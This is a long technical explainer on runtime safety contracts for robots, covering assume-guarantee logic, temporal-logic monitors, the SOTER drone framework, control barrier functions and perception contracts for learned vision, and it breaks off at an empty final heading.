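# Runtime safety contracts for robots: stating and monitoring assumptions and guarantees across layers

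## What a safety contract is and where it attaches in a robot

A runtime safety contract is a written statement of what one part of a robot assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return, in a form that a program can check while the robot runs. The idea comes from software engineering. Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, traces it to Tony Hoare's logic of 1969, in which a programmer proves that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. Phan-Minh credits the phrase "design by contract" to Bertrand Meyer. Engineers later applied the idea to machines with software inside them, such as aircraft power systems. *Contracts for System Design*, a monograph by Albert Benveniste and colleagues, gathers the theory, and papers from 2026 still use its definitions.

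These robots are embodied AI systems, which sense and act in the physical world and run at least partly on learned models. Nobody can tell from a learned model's weights what it will do in a busy corridor. A contract avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box and constraining only its inputs and outputs.

### One robot, three layers

Suppose someone hands a robot a cup of tea and tells it to take the tea to room 12, at the far end of a corridor. The semantic layer interprets the instruction, the building's rules and the scene. It must link "room 12" to a particular door and "tea" to the cup on the tray, which roboticists call grounding. It must also apply the building's rule that robots go slowly with hot liquids. The planning layer turns the goal into a sequence of actions: leave the kitchen, turn left, follow the corridor, stop at the fourth door. The control layer turns the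 current action into motor commands, many times a second.

Each layer can carry a contract. In words, they might be:

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The labels on the map match the doors, and the camera can tell a hot drink from a cold one | The goal is a room on the map, with the right speed limit attached (0.5 m/s for hot drinks) |
| Planning | The goal is a room on the map, with the right speed limit attached | No action in the plan exceeds the limit |
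| Control | The plan never asks for more than 0.5 m/s, and nobody steps out less than 1.5 m ahead of the robot or walks into it | The robot stays at least 0.40 m from people |

All the numbers except the last are illustrative. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) requires a simulated warehouse robot that crosses a worker's path to keep a clearance of 0.40 m.

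A robot can also be divided into layers in other ways. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of embodied AI using four layers: sensors and motors, middleware, decision-making, and cloud services. The tea robot's entire table fits inside the decision-making layer. The survey presents this scheme as one among several. Some robots use a single network to turn camera images directly into motion, so they have no boundary between planning and control where a contract could attach. The survey also observes that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start, which is a good reason to write contracts that fit together.

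### The pair (A, G)

Formally, an assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete run, described by the value of every variable (the robot's position, its speed, the distance to the nearest person) at every moment. A contains the runs in which the surroundings are as the component assumes, and G contains the runs in which the component does what it guarantees. A component satisfies the contract if every run it can produce that lies in A also lies in G. This condition is "if A, then G", which in ordinary logic is equivalent to "G or not A". Theorists usually replace G with "G or not A" and call the result a saturated contract. The same components satisfy it, and it makes the algebra easier.

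A contract can first be checked for consistency and compatibility. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, call a contract consistent if some component could satisfy it, and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. Both tests are weak. For example, a contract that assumes an empty building is compatible, but it is of little use in an office with people in it.

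Refinement lets an engineer swap one component for another. One contract refines another if it accepts every environment the other accepts and promises at least as much. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls this relation dominance. A new controller that handles plans of up to 0.8 m/s and keeps 0.50 m from people refines the contract in the table, so it can go into the robot without changes to the planner. A controller that keeps 1 m from people but needs a dry floor does not refine it, because the contract in the table does not assume a dry floor.

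Composition gives the contract of two components working together. For saturated contracts the combined guarantee is G₁ ∩ G₂, and the combined assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that the system satisfies when each component meets its own. The formula for the assumption looks odd, and the tea robot shows what it is for. Write:

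- *m* for "the goal is a room on the map, with the right speed limit attached"
- *s* for "the plan stays at or below 0.5 m/s"
- *n* for "nobody steps out too close or walks into the robot"
- *c* for "the robot keeps its 0.40 m"

With tea on the tray, the planner's contract is (*m*, *s*) and the controller's is (*s* and *n*, *c*). In any run where *m* and *n* hold and both components satisfy their contracts, the planner guarantees *s* because *m* holds, and the controller then guarantees *c* because *s* and *n* hold. So the two together satisfy (*m* and *n*, *c*). The second half of the odd formula lets us remove the speed condition from the assumptions, since the planner guarantees it. The planner's guarantee is said to discharge the controller's assumption.

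The semantic layer discharges *m* in the same way. No layer delivers the few assumptions that remain: the labels match the doors, the camera can tell hot from cold, and nobody steps out too close. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) builds such a "contract chain", in which the lowest layer assumes that speed stays under a cap and that conditions stay inside the operational design domain (the conditions that the system's certification covers), and the layer above delivers both. I think the second is inherently harder to deliver, because software can cap speed directly but can't dry a wet floor and can only keep the robot off it.

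Dependencies also run the other way. In the warehouse robot of Damera and colleagues, the perception component locates people with the promised accuracy only if the robot does not turn too fast, because in a quick turn the camera image and the laser scan no longer match. So perception and the controller rely on each other. (Damera and colleagues use an operation called the contract quotient to compute what a missing component must guarantee, including what its neighbours assume about it.) Such circular dependencies need care because if two components each assume only that the other meets its guarantee, and both fail in the same run, neither has broken its contract.

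### When the assumption fails

If somebody walks out of a doorway half a metre in front of the robot, it brakes too late and spills the tea on them. The controller's assumption was false in this run, so "not A, or G" is true, and the controller has satisfied its contract. This is a void contract, one whose guarantee no longer binds because its assumption has failed. *A Science of CPS Robustness*, a set of slides on systems that join software to physical machinery, states, "If the assumption is violated, nothing can be said about the guarantee."

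Phan-Minh gives a more troubling example, a parking garage that uses robot valets. One of the contract's assumptions is that each valet can park and fetch cars at a certain speed. If one car gets a flat tyre, the assumption fails for the valet assigned to it, and the contract then allows every other valet in the garage to abandon its work. This is unintended, but it follows from the contract's logic. He also objects that a guarantee must be very weak if it has to hold in the worst case the assumption allows, such as when one valet is abnormally slow.

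One can try to repair the logic. Phan-Minh's reactive contracts tie changes in the assumption to changes in what the system must guarantee, and the slides propose a temporal logic with five truth values, so that a small breach of the assumption permits only a small breach of the guarantee. A more modest step is to add verdicts beyond "satisfied" and "violated" to the runtime monitor, a program that checks a running system's behaviour against a stated property. A monitor that checks only "not A, or G" will report the scalding as a success. The monitor needs at least three verdicts: the contract is holding so far, the component has violated its guarantee, or the assumption failed first.

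Xiao and colleagues define three similar values for language models that call software tools, not for robots. Their monitor reports an assumption failure once no continuation of the run could satisfy the assumption. It reports a violation once no continuation could satisfy the guarantee, provided the assumption can still be satisfied. Otherwise the contract stays active.

It matters whether the assumption or the guarantee fails first. Suppose the robot passes 0.35 m from a man standing by the wall, and three seconds later a child runs into the robot. Over the whole run the assumption is false, so the formula excuses the earlier near miss as well as the collision, although the child had nothing to do with the near miss. The end-of-session value in Xiao and colleagues' scheme also excuses it, even though their monitor would have reported the violation when it happened. Damera and colleagues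 instead count a failure against a component if its assumption held at every control tick up to and including the one that decides the failure, regardless of what happens afterwards. They keep a separate verdict for cases where the assumption and guarantee fail on the same tick, since the record cannot show which failed first.

### Formulas a program can check

The contracts in the table are English sentences, and a monitor needs something stricter. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. It adds to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" a few operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The rule that the robot must not set off before the lid is on the cup becomes

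¬drive **U** lid_on

which reads "not driving, until the lid is on". A monitor for this formula sees only the run up to the present moment. If the robot drives off without the lid, the verdict is false, and nothing later can change it. If the lid goes on first, the verdict is true, also for good. While the robot stands in the kitchen with an open cup, the monitor cannot say either way. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes this third verdict as "?" and traces it to the fact that a monitor has a finite beginning of a run that might go on forever. Many safety rules never get past it on the good side. "The robot never touches anyone" can turn false at any moment but cannot turn true while the robot is still running, so the best that a monitor can offer is "not yet".

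Propositions like *lid_on* are either true or false, whereas much of what matters in a robot is a measured quantity. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, adds comparisons with numbers and bounds on time. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give an example from electronics: once a trigger fires, a signal has 600 time units to drop below a threshold, and must then stay there for at least 300. For the tea robot, with *d* the distance in metres to the nearest person, the clearance rule over the first two seconds is

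□<sub>[0,2]</sub> (d ≥ 0.40)

where the box stands for "always" and the brackets give the time window in seconds.

STL formulas also have a robustness, a signed number saying by how much a run satisfies or violates the formula. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, worked out this reading for a closely related logic. The rules are short. A comparison such as *d* ≥ 0.40 has robustness *d* − 0.40. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "always" takes the minimum over the time window. Suppose the robot measures its distance once a second and gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35 m. The margins are

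0.9 − 0.40 = 0.50, 0.6 − 0.40 = 0.20, 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05

and the smallest of them is −0.05 m. The run violates the rule, by five centimetres.

A monitor that reports only violations would have reported nothing until the third measurement. Reporting the margin gives the robot a chance to slow down earlier, because the margin had already shrunk from 0.50 to 0.20 m at the second measurement. Margins can also be used to compare attempts. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) gives an example of two motions with robustness 0.1 and −0.05, the second of which cuts through a region the robot should avoid.

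Robustness is the minimum margin over time, so a tenth of a second at 0.35 m gives the same value as a minute at that distance. It also covers only the moments when the distance was measured. If the distance sensor can be off by 0.10 m, we can't tell from a robustness of −0.05 m whether the true clearance ever fell below 0.40 m.

### Checking beforehand, monitoring and enforcement

A contract can serve different purposes depending on when a program checks it. Before execution, a program can examine a plan or a model of the system. The thorough way to do this is model checking, which tests whether a property holds on every possible run of a model. During execution, a monitor follows only the run in progress. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) combines the two by verifying the plan in advance, then testing one set of conditions before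 each action and another after it. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which proposes contracts for robots' software modules, treats the two as complementary because monitoring catches sensor noise, timing jitter and unexpected obstacles, which no advance check can predict.

Enforcement, unlike either of these, changes what the robot does by altering or blocking an action to make the property hold. One common tool is the control barrier function, a function of the robot's state that limits commands to keep that state in a safe set. If the controller commands 0.5 m/s and only 0.3 m/s is safe with a person that close, the command is reduced to 0.3 m/s. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* describes the correction as minimal, with commands that are already safe passing through unchanged.

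A program can enforce a contract only on the robot's own actions. It can refuse a motor command, but it cannot make a pedestrian step back. When an assumption about the surroundings fails, the robot therefore has to rely on a fallback, the behaviour it switches to when a monitor reports a problem. The fallback is usually to stop. The monitor in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* halts the robot at any violation and then rejects every later action, so that the planner cannot override it. This seems right for many tasks, but a hard stop may spill an open cup of tea, and a robot stopped across a corridor is itself an obstacle. The fallback also depends on assumptions, such as working brakes.

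A proved contract still needs monitoring because the proof shows only that the guarantee G holds if the assumption A does, not that A holds. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain that software designers can verify the guarantee in advance, but the assumption describes an environment that is not fixed until the component is running in it. They propose extending the contract to "A implies G, and not A implies Alarm". One might hope to establish A once for a robot in a closed factory cell, but a corridor is open to anyone. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) lists what can break an embodied system's assumptions after deployment: scenes unlike the training data, degraded sensors, unforeseen environments, and people changing how they behave around the robot.

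An alarm for "not A" is easier to specify than to build. Sokolsky and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a small program that adds up distances from a stream of GPS points, one point per line. If a sensor upgrade adds an altitude to each point, the first version misreads the stream and its monitor soon raises alarms, while the second ignores the altitude and still works correctly. If the line breaks disappear, the first version still works correctly, but the second reads only the first point and produces a wrong total. Its monitor raises no alarm because every value the program read was in range.

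Sometimes no better monitor exists. Bollig gives an example of a system whose faulty and healthy runs look identical to the observer, so no program can detect the fault from those observations. In another example, the evidence always appears eventually, but there is no limit on the delay. A wet patch of floor that looks dry to the camera is similarly undetectable until the wheels slip.

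## SOTER: a contract on the control layer of a drone

Contracts are easiest to write for the control layer, because their terms are distances, speeds and battery charge, which a program can compare with a limit. SOTER, a framework for programming robots, attaches such contracts to a drone's software. It builds on an older design called Simplex.

### The Simplex idea

Simplex lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify. This untrusted advanced controller runs the machine most of the time. A trusted safe controller, which is simpler and usually slower, stands by, and a switch gives it control while it can still recover the machine.

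Lui Sha, who pioneered the design, explains the principle with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). An engineer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. The system runs the fast program first and checks that the resulting list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. A small trusted program also prevents the fast one from adding, deleting or altering items. The final output is therefore correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

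A robot can't copy this exactly, because often nobody can tell whether a motor command is "correct". Sha instead checks the state the command would lead to, and lets the command through if the safe controller could cope with that state. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new controller and a second one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the second one can handle.

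The untrusted controller can also be a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016 and whose aircraft then fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program that monitored the aircraft's path rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

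### SOTER's module and its switching rule

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, turn this design into a building block with six parts:

- an advanced controller, which may be a neural network or somebody else's code
- a safe controller
- a decision module, which chooses between them
- a check period Δ, the time between two runs of the decision module
- a safe set, containing the states the drone must never leave
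- a smaller "safer" set inside it, where the advanced controller may take over again

The module starts with the safe controller in charge. Every Δ, the decision module reads the drone's current state and applies this rule:

1. If the advanced controller is in charge, compute every state the drone could reach within 2Δ under any commands at all. If even one of them lies outside the safe set, switch to the safe controller.
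2. If the safe controller is in charge and the drone is in the safer set, switch back to the advanced controller.
3. Otherwise, change nothing.

The look-ahead is 2Δ and not Δ because two delays can add up. After a check that finds no danger, the advanced controller flies unsupervised for one period. If the next check finds danger, the safe controller may need up to another period before it issues its first command.

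Desai and colleagues prove that the drone never leaves the safe set if three conditions hold. All the programs must run on schedule, at least once every Δ. The safe controller must keep the drone in the safe set indefinitely from any state in that set. And from any state in the safer set, no sequence of commands may take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. (A fourth condition, that the safe controller eventually brings the drone into the safer set, affects only performance. Without it the drone might never get its fast controller back.)

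The contract's guarantee G is that the drone stays in the safe set, and its assumption A includes the conditions. The proof uses only one fact about the advanced controller, the range of commands it can output, so the design suits learned controllers.

### Where the switch must happen

Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at its top speed of 3 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is speed and *b* is braking deceleration. This gives 9/6 = 1.5 m, so at this speed the drone is in the safe set only if it is at least 1.5 m from the wall. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the same formula in its proofs.

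Let Δ be 0.15 s, the period in Desai and colleagues' sample code. The drone covers 0.45 m in one period and 0.9 m in two. The decision module must therefore switch if the drone is less than 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 m from the wall at any check.

In the worst case, the drone is exactly 2.4 m from the wall at one check, which leaves the advanced controller in charge. At the next check the drone is at 1.95 m, and control switches to the safe controller. Its first command comes 0.15 s later, at 1.5 m, and the drone stops just as it reaches the wall. With a look-ahead of only Δ, the check at 1.95 m would have detected no danger, so the switch would have come one period later and the drone would have hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

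At top speed, the switching distance is *v*²/(2*b*) + 2*v*Δ. A check period of 0.5 s would increase this distance to 4.5 m, so the slow controller would fly the drone through much of a narrow street.

Below top speed, the rule switches controllers earlier than the drone's current speed requires. The decision module treats the advanced controller as a black box, so it has to allow for sudden acceleration toward the wall. At 1.5 m/s, the drone could stop in 0.38 m. But if it can accelerate at 3 m/s², then in 0.3 s it could cover 0.59 m and reach 2.4 m/s, from which stopping takes another 0.96 m. The module therefore switches about 1.55 m from the wall, four times the distance the drone needs to stop from 1.5 m/s.

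The same calculation determines when the drone may return to the advanced controller. A drone hovering at rest can use up at most 0.27 m this way, so at 0.5 m from the wall it may return at once. If it stopped closer than 0.27 m, the safe controller must first back it away. Programmers can choose a smaller safer set, which keeps the drone under the slow, safe controller for longer but makes it less likely to switch back and forth between controllers.

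The safe set has to account for speed as well as position. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will. Desai and colleagues describe the safe set in their drone tests as the region that no obstacle occupies. If that description is taken literally, no safe controller could satisfy the second condition, because a drone inside the region could already be moving too fast to avoid a collision.

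The example also assumes that the wall does not move. While the drone brakes for one second, a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.5 m. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* accounts for this extra distance for ground robots. SOTER's drone study assumes that all obstacles are static and known in advance, and that there is no wind.

### The drone experiments, 2018 to 2020

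The drone had to patrol a model city. Desai and colleagues first flew it without protection. The controller that came with its autopilot overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. A controller built from data usually followed a figure-of-eight path closely but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it.

The autopilot's controller was then wrapped in a SOTER module. The drone flew a course between four points in an average of 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds with the module switching between them.

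Two more modules protected the battery and the route planner. The battery module lands the drone once some commands could, within 2Δ, drain the charge below what a landing from maximum height needs. It lets the mission resume only above 85% charge. The researchers planted bugs in a standard route-planning algorithm so that some routes ran through obstacles, and the planner module guarded against those routes. The guarantees of all three modules hold at the same time provided that no two modules write to the same output.

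The main test was 104 hours of simulated flight between random points, about 1,505 km in all. In 109 cases, a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure. The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. The drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough.

These crashes deserve more attention than the paper gives them. If they come on top of the 109 successful takeovers, as the wording suggests, the protection failed in nearly a quarter of the cases where the drone needed it. The crashes don't disprove the theorem, because its first condition, that every program runs on schedule, was not met. But this means the contract guaranteed nothing in those cases, and no monitor was checking the schedule. Sha had listed timeliness in 2008 among the properties that engineers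 must verify in such a design. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes. That seems plausible, but they left it for future work. They also report no crash count for the unprotected drone over the same 104 hours, so it is hard to say how much the modules helped.

Two years later, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, moved the framework to the Robot Operating System, the most common software platform for robots. They simulated a drone in a walled 5×5 grid and a pair of wheeled delivery robots, but did not report failure counts. In this version, Δ is a number of waypoints ahead on the planned route, not a length of time. Looking two waypoints ahead instead of one kept the drone further from the walls. But the travel time between waypoints is not fixed, so the 2Δ argument does not carry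 over without a limit on how long each leg takes.

The delivery robots had three monitors, for collisions, for leaving the grid and for low battery. When several raise an alarm at once, the robot needs a rule for which safe controller to use. Shivakumar and colleagues ranked the monitors by hand in that order, with low battery last, so a robot waiting for another to pass could in principle run out of charge.

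### Correcting the command instead of switching

SOTER switches entirely from one controller to another. A control barrier function intervenes less, because the same controller keeps running and a filter only corrects its commands.

The engineer first chooses a function *h* of the robot's state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

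ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this form of the condition and demonstrated it in simulation on cruise control and lane keeping for cars. One attraction is that the filter doesn't need to compute the set of reachable states, as SOTER's decision module must.

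Take a robot rolling at speed *v* straight towards a person who is standing still. The margin is the distance *d* minus the minimum distance *d*<sub>min</sub>, and it shrinks at rate *v*. If α simply multiplies the margin by a constant, the condition becomes

v ≤ α (d − d<sub>min</sub>)

With a minimum distance of 0.4 m and α equal to 1 per second, the robot's speed limit is 0.6 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m, 0.3 m/s at 0.7 m, and 0.1 m/s at 0.5 m. If the planner commands a constant 0.5 m/s, the filter does not change the command until the robot is 0.9 m away, then slows the robot smoothly.

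A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer and brake harder at the end. If noise pushes the robot to 0.3 m, the limit is −0.1 m/s, so it has to back away. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) count this return towards the safe set as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors can push a real robot out of the set.

When a robot can move in several directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the permitted command closest to the one the controller asked for. Sometimes no command is permitted. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the safety condition requires more than the motors can deliver, and derives ways to test for this in advance. If the person in the example walks towards the robot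 at 1 m/s, a robot 1.0 m away would have to reverse at 0.4 m/s, which it can't do if there is a wall right behind it.

Researchers now also put these filters around large learned models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites several filters for the output of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

### Assumptions that nobody monitors

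Both kinds of protection take some things for granted.

SOTER's guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the drone's state, because Desai and colleagues treat the state estimators as trusted. If a distance sensor reads 0.2 m too far, the filter in the example will let the robot approach to 0.2 m from the person, while the margin it computes never goes negative. Rober, Jia and How (2026) demonstrated this kind of failure on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. The robot's estimate of its own position drifted, and with a standard filter it collided with an obstacle. With their improved filter, it passed without a collision. However, that filter needs a known bound on the estimation error, and the learned version used on the robot has no formal guarantee.

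Another is a correct model of how the robot moves. The one-dimensional filter assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed instantly. Suppose the wheels can brake at only 0.2 m/s² on a wet floor. From 0.6 m/s the robot needs 0.9 m to stop, so if it starts braking 1.0 m from the person, it stops only 0.1 m away, even though every command it received was within the limit. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) adds a margin to the barrier condition to absorb such error, but the guarantee then depends on the margin being big enough.

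SOTER and other Simplex designs, including newer ones, also depend on a safe controller that works. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer reports which limits the learned layer's proposal broke and requests another before overriding it. The proof assumes that the safety layer can always produce a safe action and is operating within the conditions for which its engineers validated it, but the algorithm tests neither assumption.

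The safe controller also usually shares a computer and a battery with the controller it is supposed to replace. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a fault in shared scheduling, memory, power or state estimation can disable a robot's policy and its safeguards together. SOTER's 34 crashes were scheduling failures of this sort.

### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

The code that runs can also differ from the design that was proved safe. LeanSafeHRC, from November 2026, closes this gap for one part of the system, a monitor for robots that work alongside people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language that supports both running programs and machine-checking proofs about them. Rashid (2026) proves his theorems about the same definitions that execute.

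The monitor takes in the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present, the robot's operating mode and an emergency signal. It compares the measurements with four fixed thresholds: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. From these it computes one of four risk levels, and each level has its own response:

| Risk level | Example | Response |
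|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person beyond the warning distance | Continue |
| Warning | Person inside the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person inside the stop distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves that the monitor always picks a response that the policy permits for the current risk level, and never a harsher one than the policy requires. He also proves that it lets the robot carry on unrestricted only when the level is "safe". These results hold for every possible input, which testing could not establish. When he ran the monitor on seven made-up situations from an assembly task, it responded as proved.

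The theorems take the sensor readings and thresholds as given. They hold for any thresholds, so every proof would still be valid with a stop distance of one centimetre. The monitor does not relate the stop distance to the robot's speed or brakes, which was the difficulty in the drone example. It judges each moment separately and has no model of motion. Rashid says that whoever installs the monitor must validate the thresholds, and that he has not yet connected it to a physical robot or a live sensor.

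The proof covers the part of the system that was probably least likely to fail, because a table of four risk levels and four responses is short enough to check by eye. SOTER's decision logic was also correct in all 34 crashes.

### Amazon's proposed supervisor

A plan from Amazon puts the monitoring elsewhere. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a set of slides by the company's global head of robotics safety for a workshop at MIT in March 2026, proposes a "Runtime Safety Supervisor" for warehouse robots that carry goods among people at up to 2 m/s. The rules resemble the contracts above. A robot must always be further from any person than its braking distance, and must not exceed 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person or 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

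The supervisor has three components. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, slow processing and failing sensors. A predictor estimates upcoming risk, and a decision engine can change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it. The design Negri uses as a baseline can only let the robot continue or make an emergency stop.

Many of the conditions this supervisor would monitor are assumptions of the contract. The robot's position estimate must be within 0.2 m of its true position 99% of the time, and the supervisor is to reset the estimate or slow the robot when it isn't. In 95% of cases, the stop command must follow within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside the braking distance. Timing needs monitoring because the delay can grow even when no component has failed. In one of Negri's scenarios, it rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds when 50 robots run in a system designed for 20. At 2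 m/s, a robot travels an extra 0.3 m during the longer delay.

Some of the requirements look loose. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar input, the robot has two seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s, and at full speed it could cover nearly 4 m in that time. Negri also doesn't explain how a robot in service would know that its position estimate is off by 0.2 m, since the proposed validation compares the estimate with ground truth, which a working robot doesn't have.

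The slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied by the architecture, but the figures are targets, not measurements. In March 2026 the simulation work was still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the first pilot, which was to run ten robots for 30 days.

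## Perception contracts: what a controller assumes about learned vision

SOTER's proof assumes that the drone's estimate of its own position is correct. Many robots get such estimates from a neural network that processes camera images, so a proof about the controller has to include some statement of how wrong the network can be. The maker of a laser rangefinder can specify its accuracy, but a network's errors vary with the light, the weather and the camera's position in ways that nobody can write down by hand.

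Perception contracts treat the network as a black box and describe only its errors. One alternative is to verify the network and the controller together. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) does this by bounding how much each pixel can change, but only for simple benchmark tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Another is to write the safety rules in terms of the network's internal representation instead of positions and speeds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a logic for this and describes writing such rules as an open challenge.

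### Conformance and correctness

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function M that assigns to each true state *x* a set M(*x*) of possible estimates. It must meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment the contract covers, the network's actual estimate lies in M(*x*).
- **Correctness:** the robot meets its safety requirement even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(*x*) at every step.

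If both hold, and the robot stays within the states the contract covers, the real robot is safe. In assume-guarantee terms, the network guarantees an estimate inside M(*x*), assuming the contract covers the state and environment, and this guarantee satisfies the controller's assumption about its input.

The two conditions can conflict, because a looser error bound is easier for the network to conform to but may not keep the controller safe. Suppose the tea robot brakes when its camera puts a standing person 1.0 m away, needs 0.3 m to stop, and must stay at least 0.40 m from the person. If the estimate can be off by 0.2 m, the robot starts braking at 0.8 m at the latest and stops 0.5 m away. With an error of 0.5 m, it could stop only 0.2 m away. The largest tolerable error is 0.3 m. Now suppose the network is accurate to 0.2 m in a lit corridor but only to 0.5 m in a dim one. It conforms to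 a contract that allows 0.5 m in both corridors, but that bound is too loose to guarantee the minimum distance. A contract that allows 0.2 m is correct, but the network conforms to it only in the lit corridor. The engineer therefore has to find both a tight enough error bound and the environments in which the network meets it.

### Learning a contract for a landing aircraft

Li and colleagues automate this search for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts about 2.3 km from the touchdown point, 120 m up, and descends at 3°. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a sequence of shrinking boxes or break off the landing. The brightness of the ambient light (from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as normal) and the angle of the sun are the two environment variables.

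The algorithm works like this:

1. Sample states and environments, run the vision software on each, and fit a curve for the typical estimate in each state. Then fit a radius around the curve that contains the required share of the samples.
2. Compute every position the aircraft could reach if the controller received any estimates the contract allows.
3. If all of these positions lie within the boxes, stop, because the contract is correct.
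4. If at some moment all of them lie outside, report the starting states as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove environments where the estimates are poor, and go back to step 1.

The number of samples comes from a standard statistical inequality, *n* = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the tolerated gap between measured and true conformance and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, *n* is about 34,500, which Li and colleagues rounded up to 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

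After 12 rounds, the algorithm had produced a contract with 92.4% measured conformance, above the 90% target. It had removed much of the brightness range below 0.6 and above 1.15, as well as a small region of nearly normal brightness where sun glare hid the runway markings. In dimmer light, the sun at the same angle helped, and the landing was safe. An engineer writing the operating conditions by hand would probably have missed both effects of the sun.

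Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the permitted conditions, and all were safe. Eight of 10 landings in the removed conditions were unsafe. When they widened the range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 landings from it failed. In a second study, on a racing drone, all 20 flights inside the permitted range of fog and light succeeded and 19 of 20 outside it failed. The method seems good at finding the conditions in which a vision system can be trusted.

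The proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract, but only 98.6% did in the 30 safe landings. About 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract, and the proof doesn't cover a landing that contains even one. One of the 30 aircraft left the region the algorithm had computed as reachable, though it stayed inside the boxes. Thirty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. For the racing drone, whose vision was more sensitive to conditions, the target conformance was only 70%.

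A guarantee for a whole run is much harder to get than one for a single image. The usual method, as Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) describe in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, is to divide the permitted chance of failure by the number of steps. For 95% confidence over 1,000 steps, the error bound for each image would need 99.995% confidence, which makes it so wide that it is rarely useful to a controller. Errors depend on the state (a camera blurs at high speed, for example), so they get tighter bounds by splitting the states into regions, chosen so that the bound still covers the entire run.

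### The inverse contract

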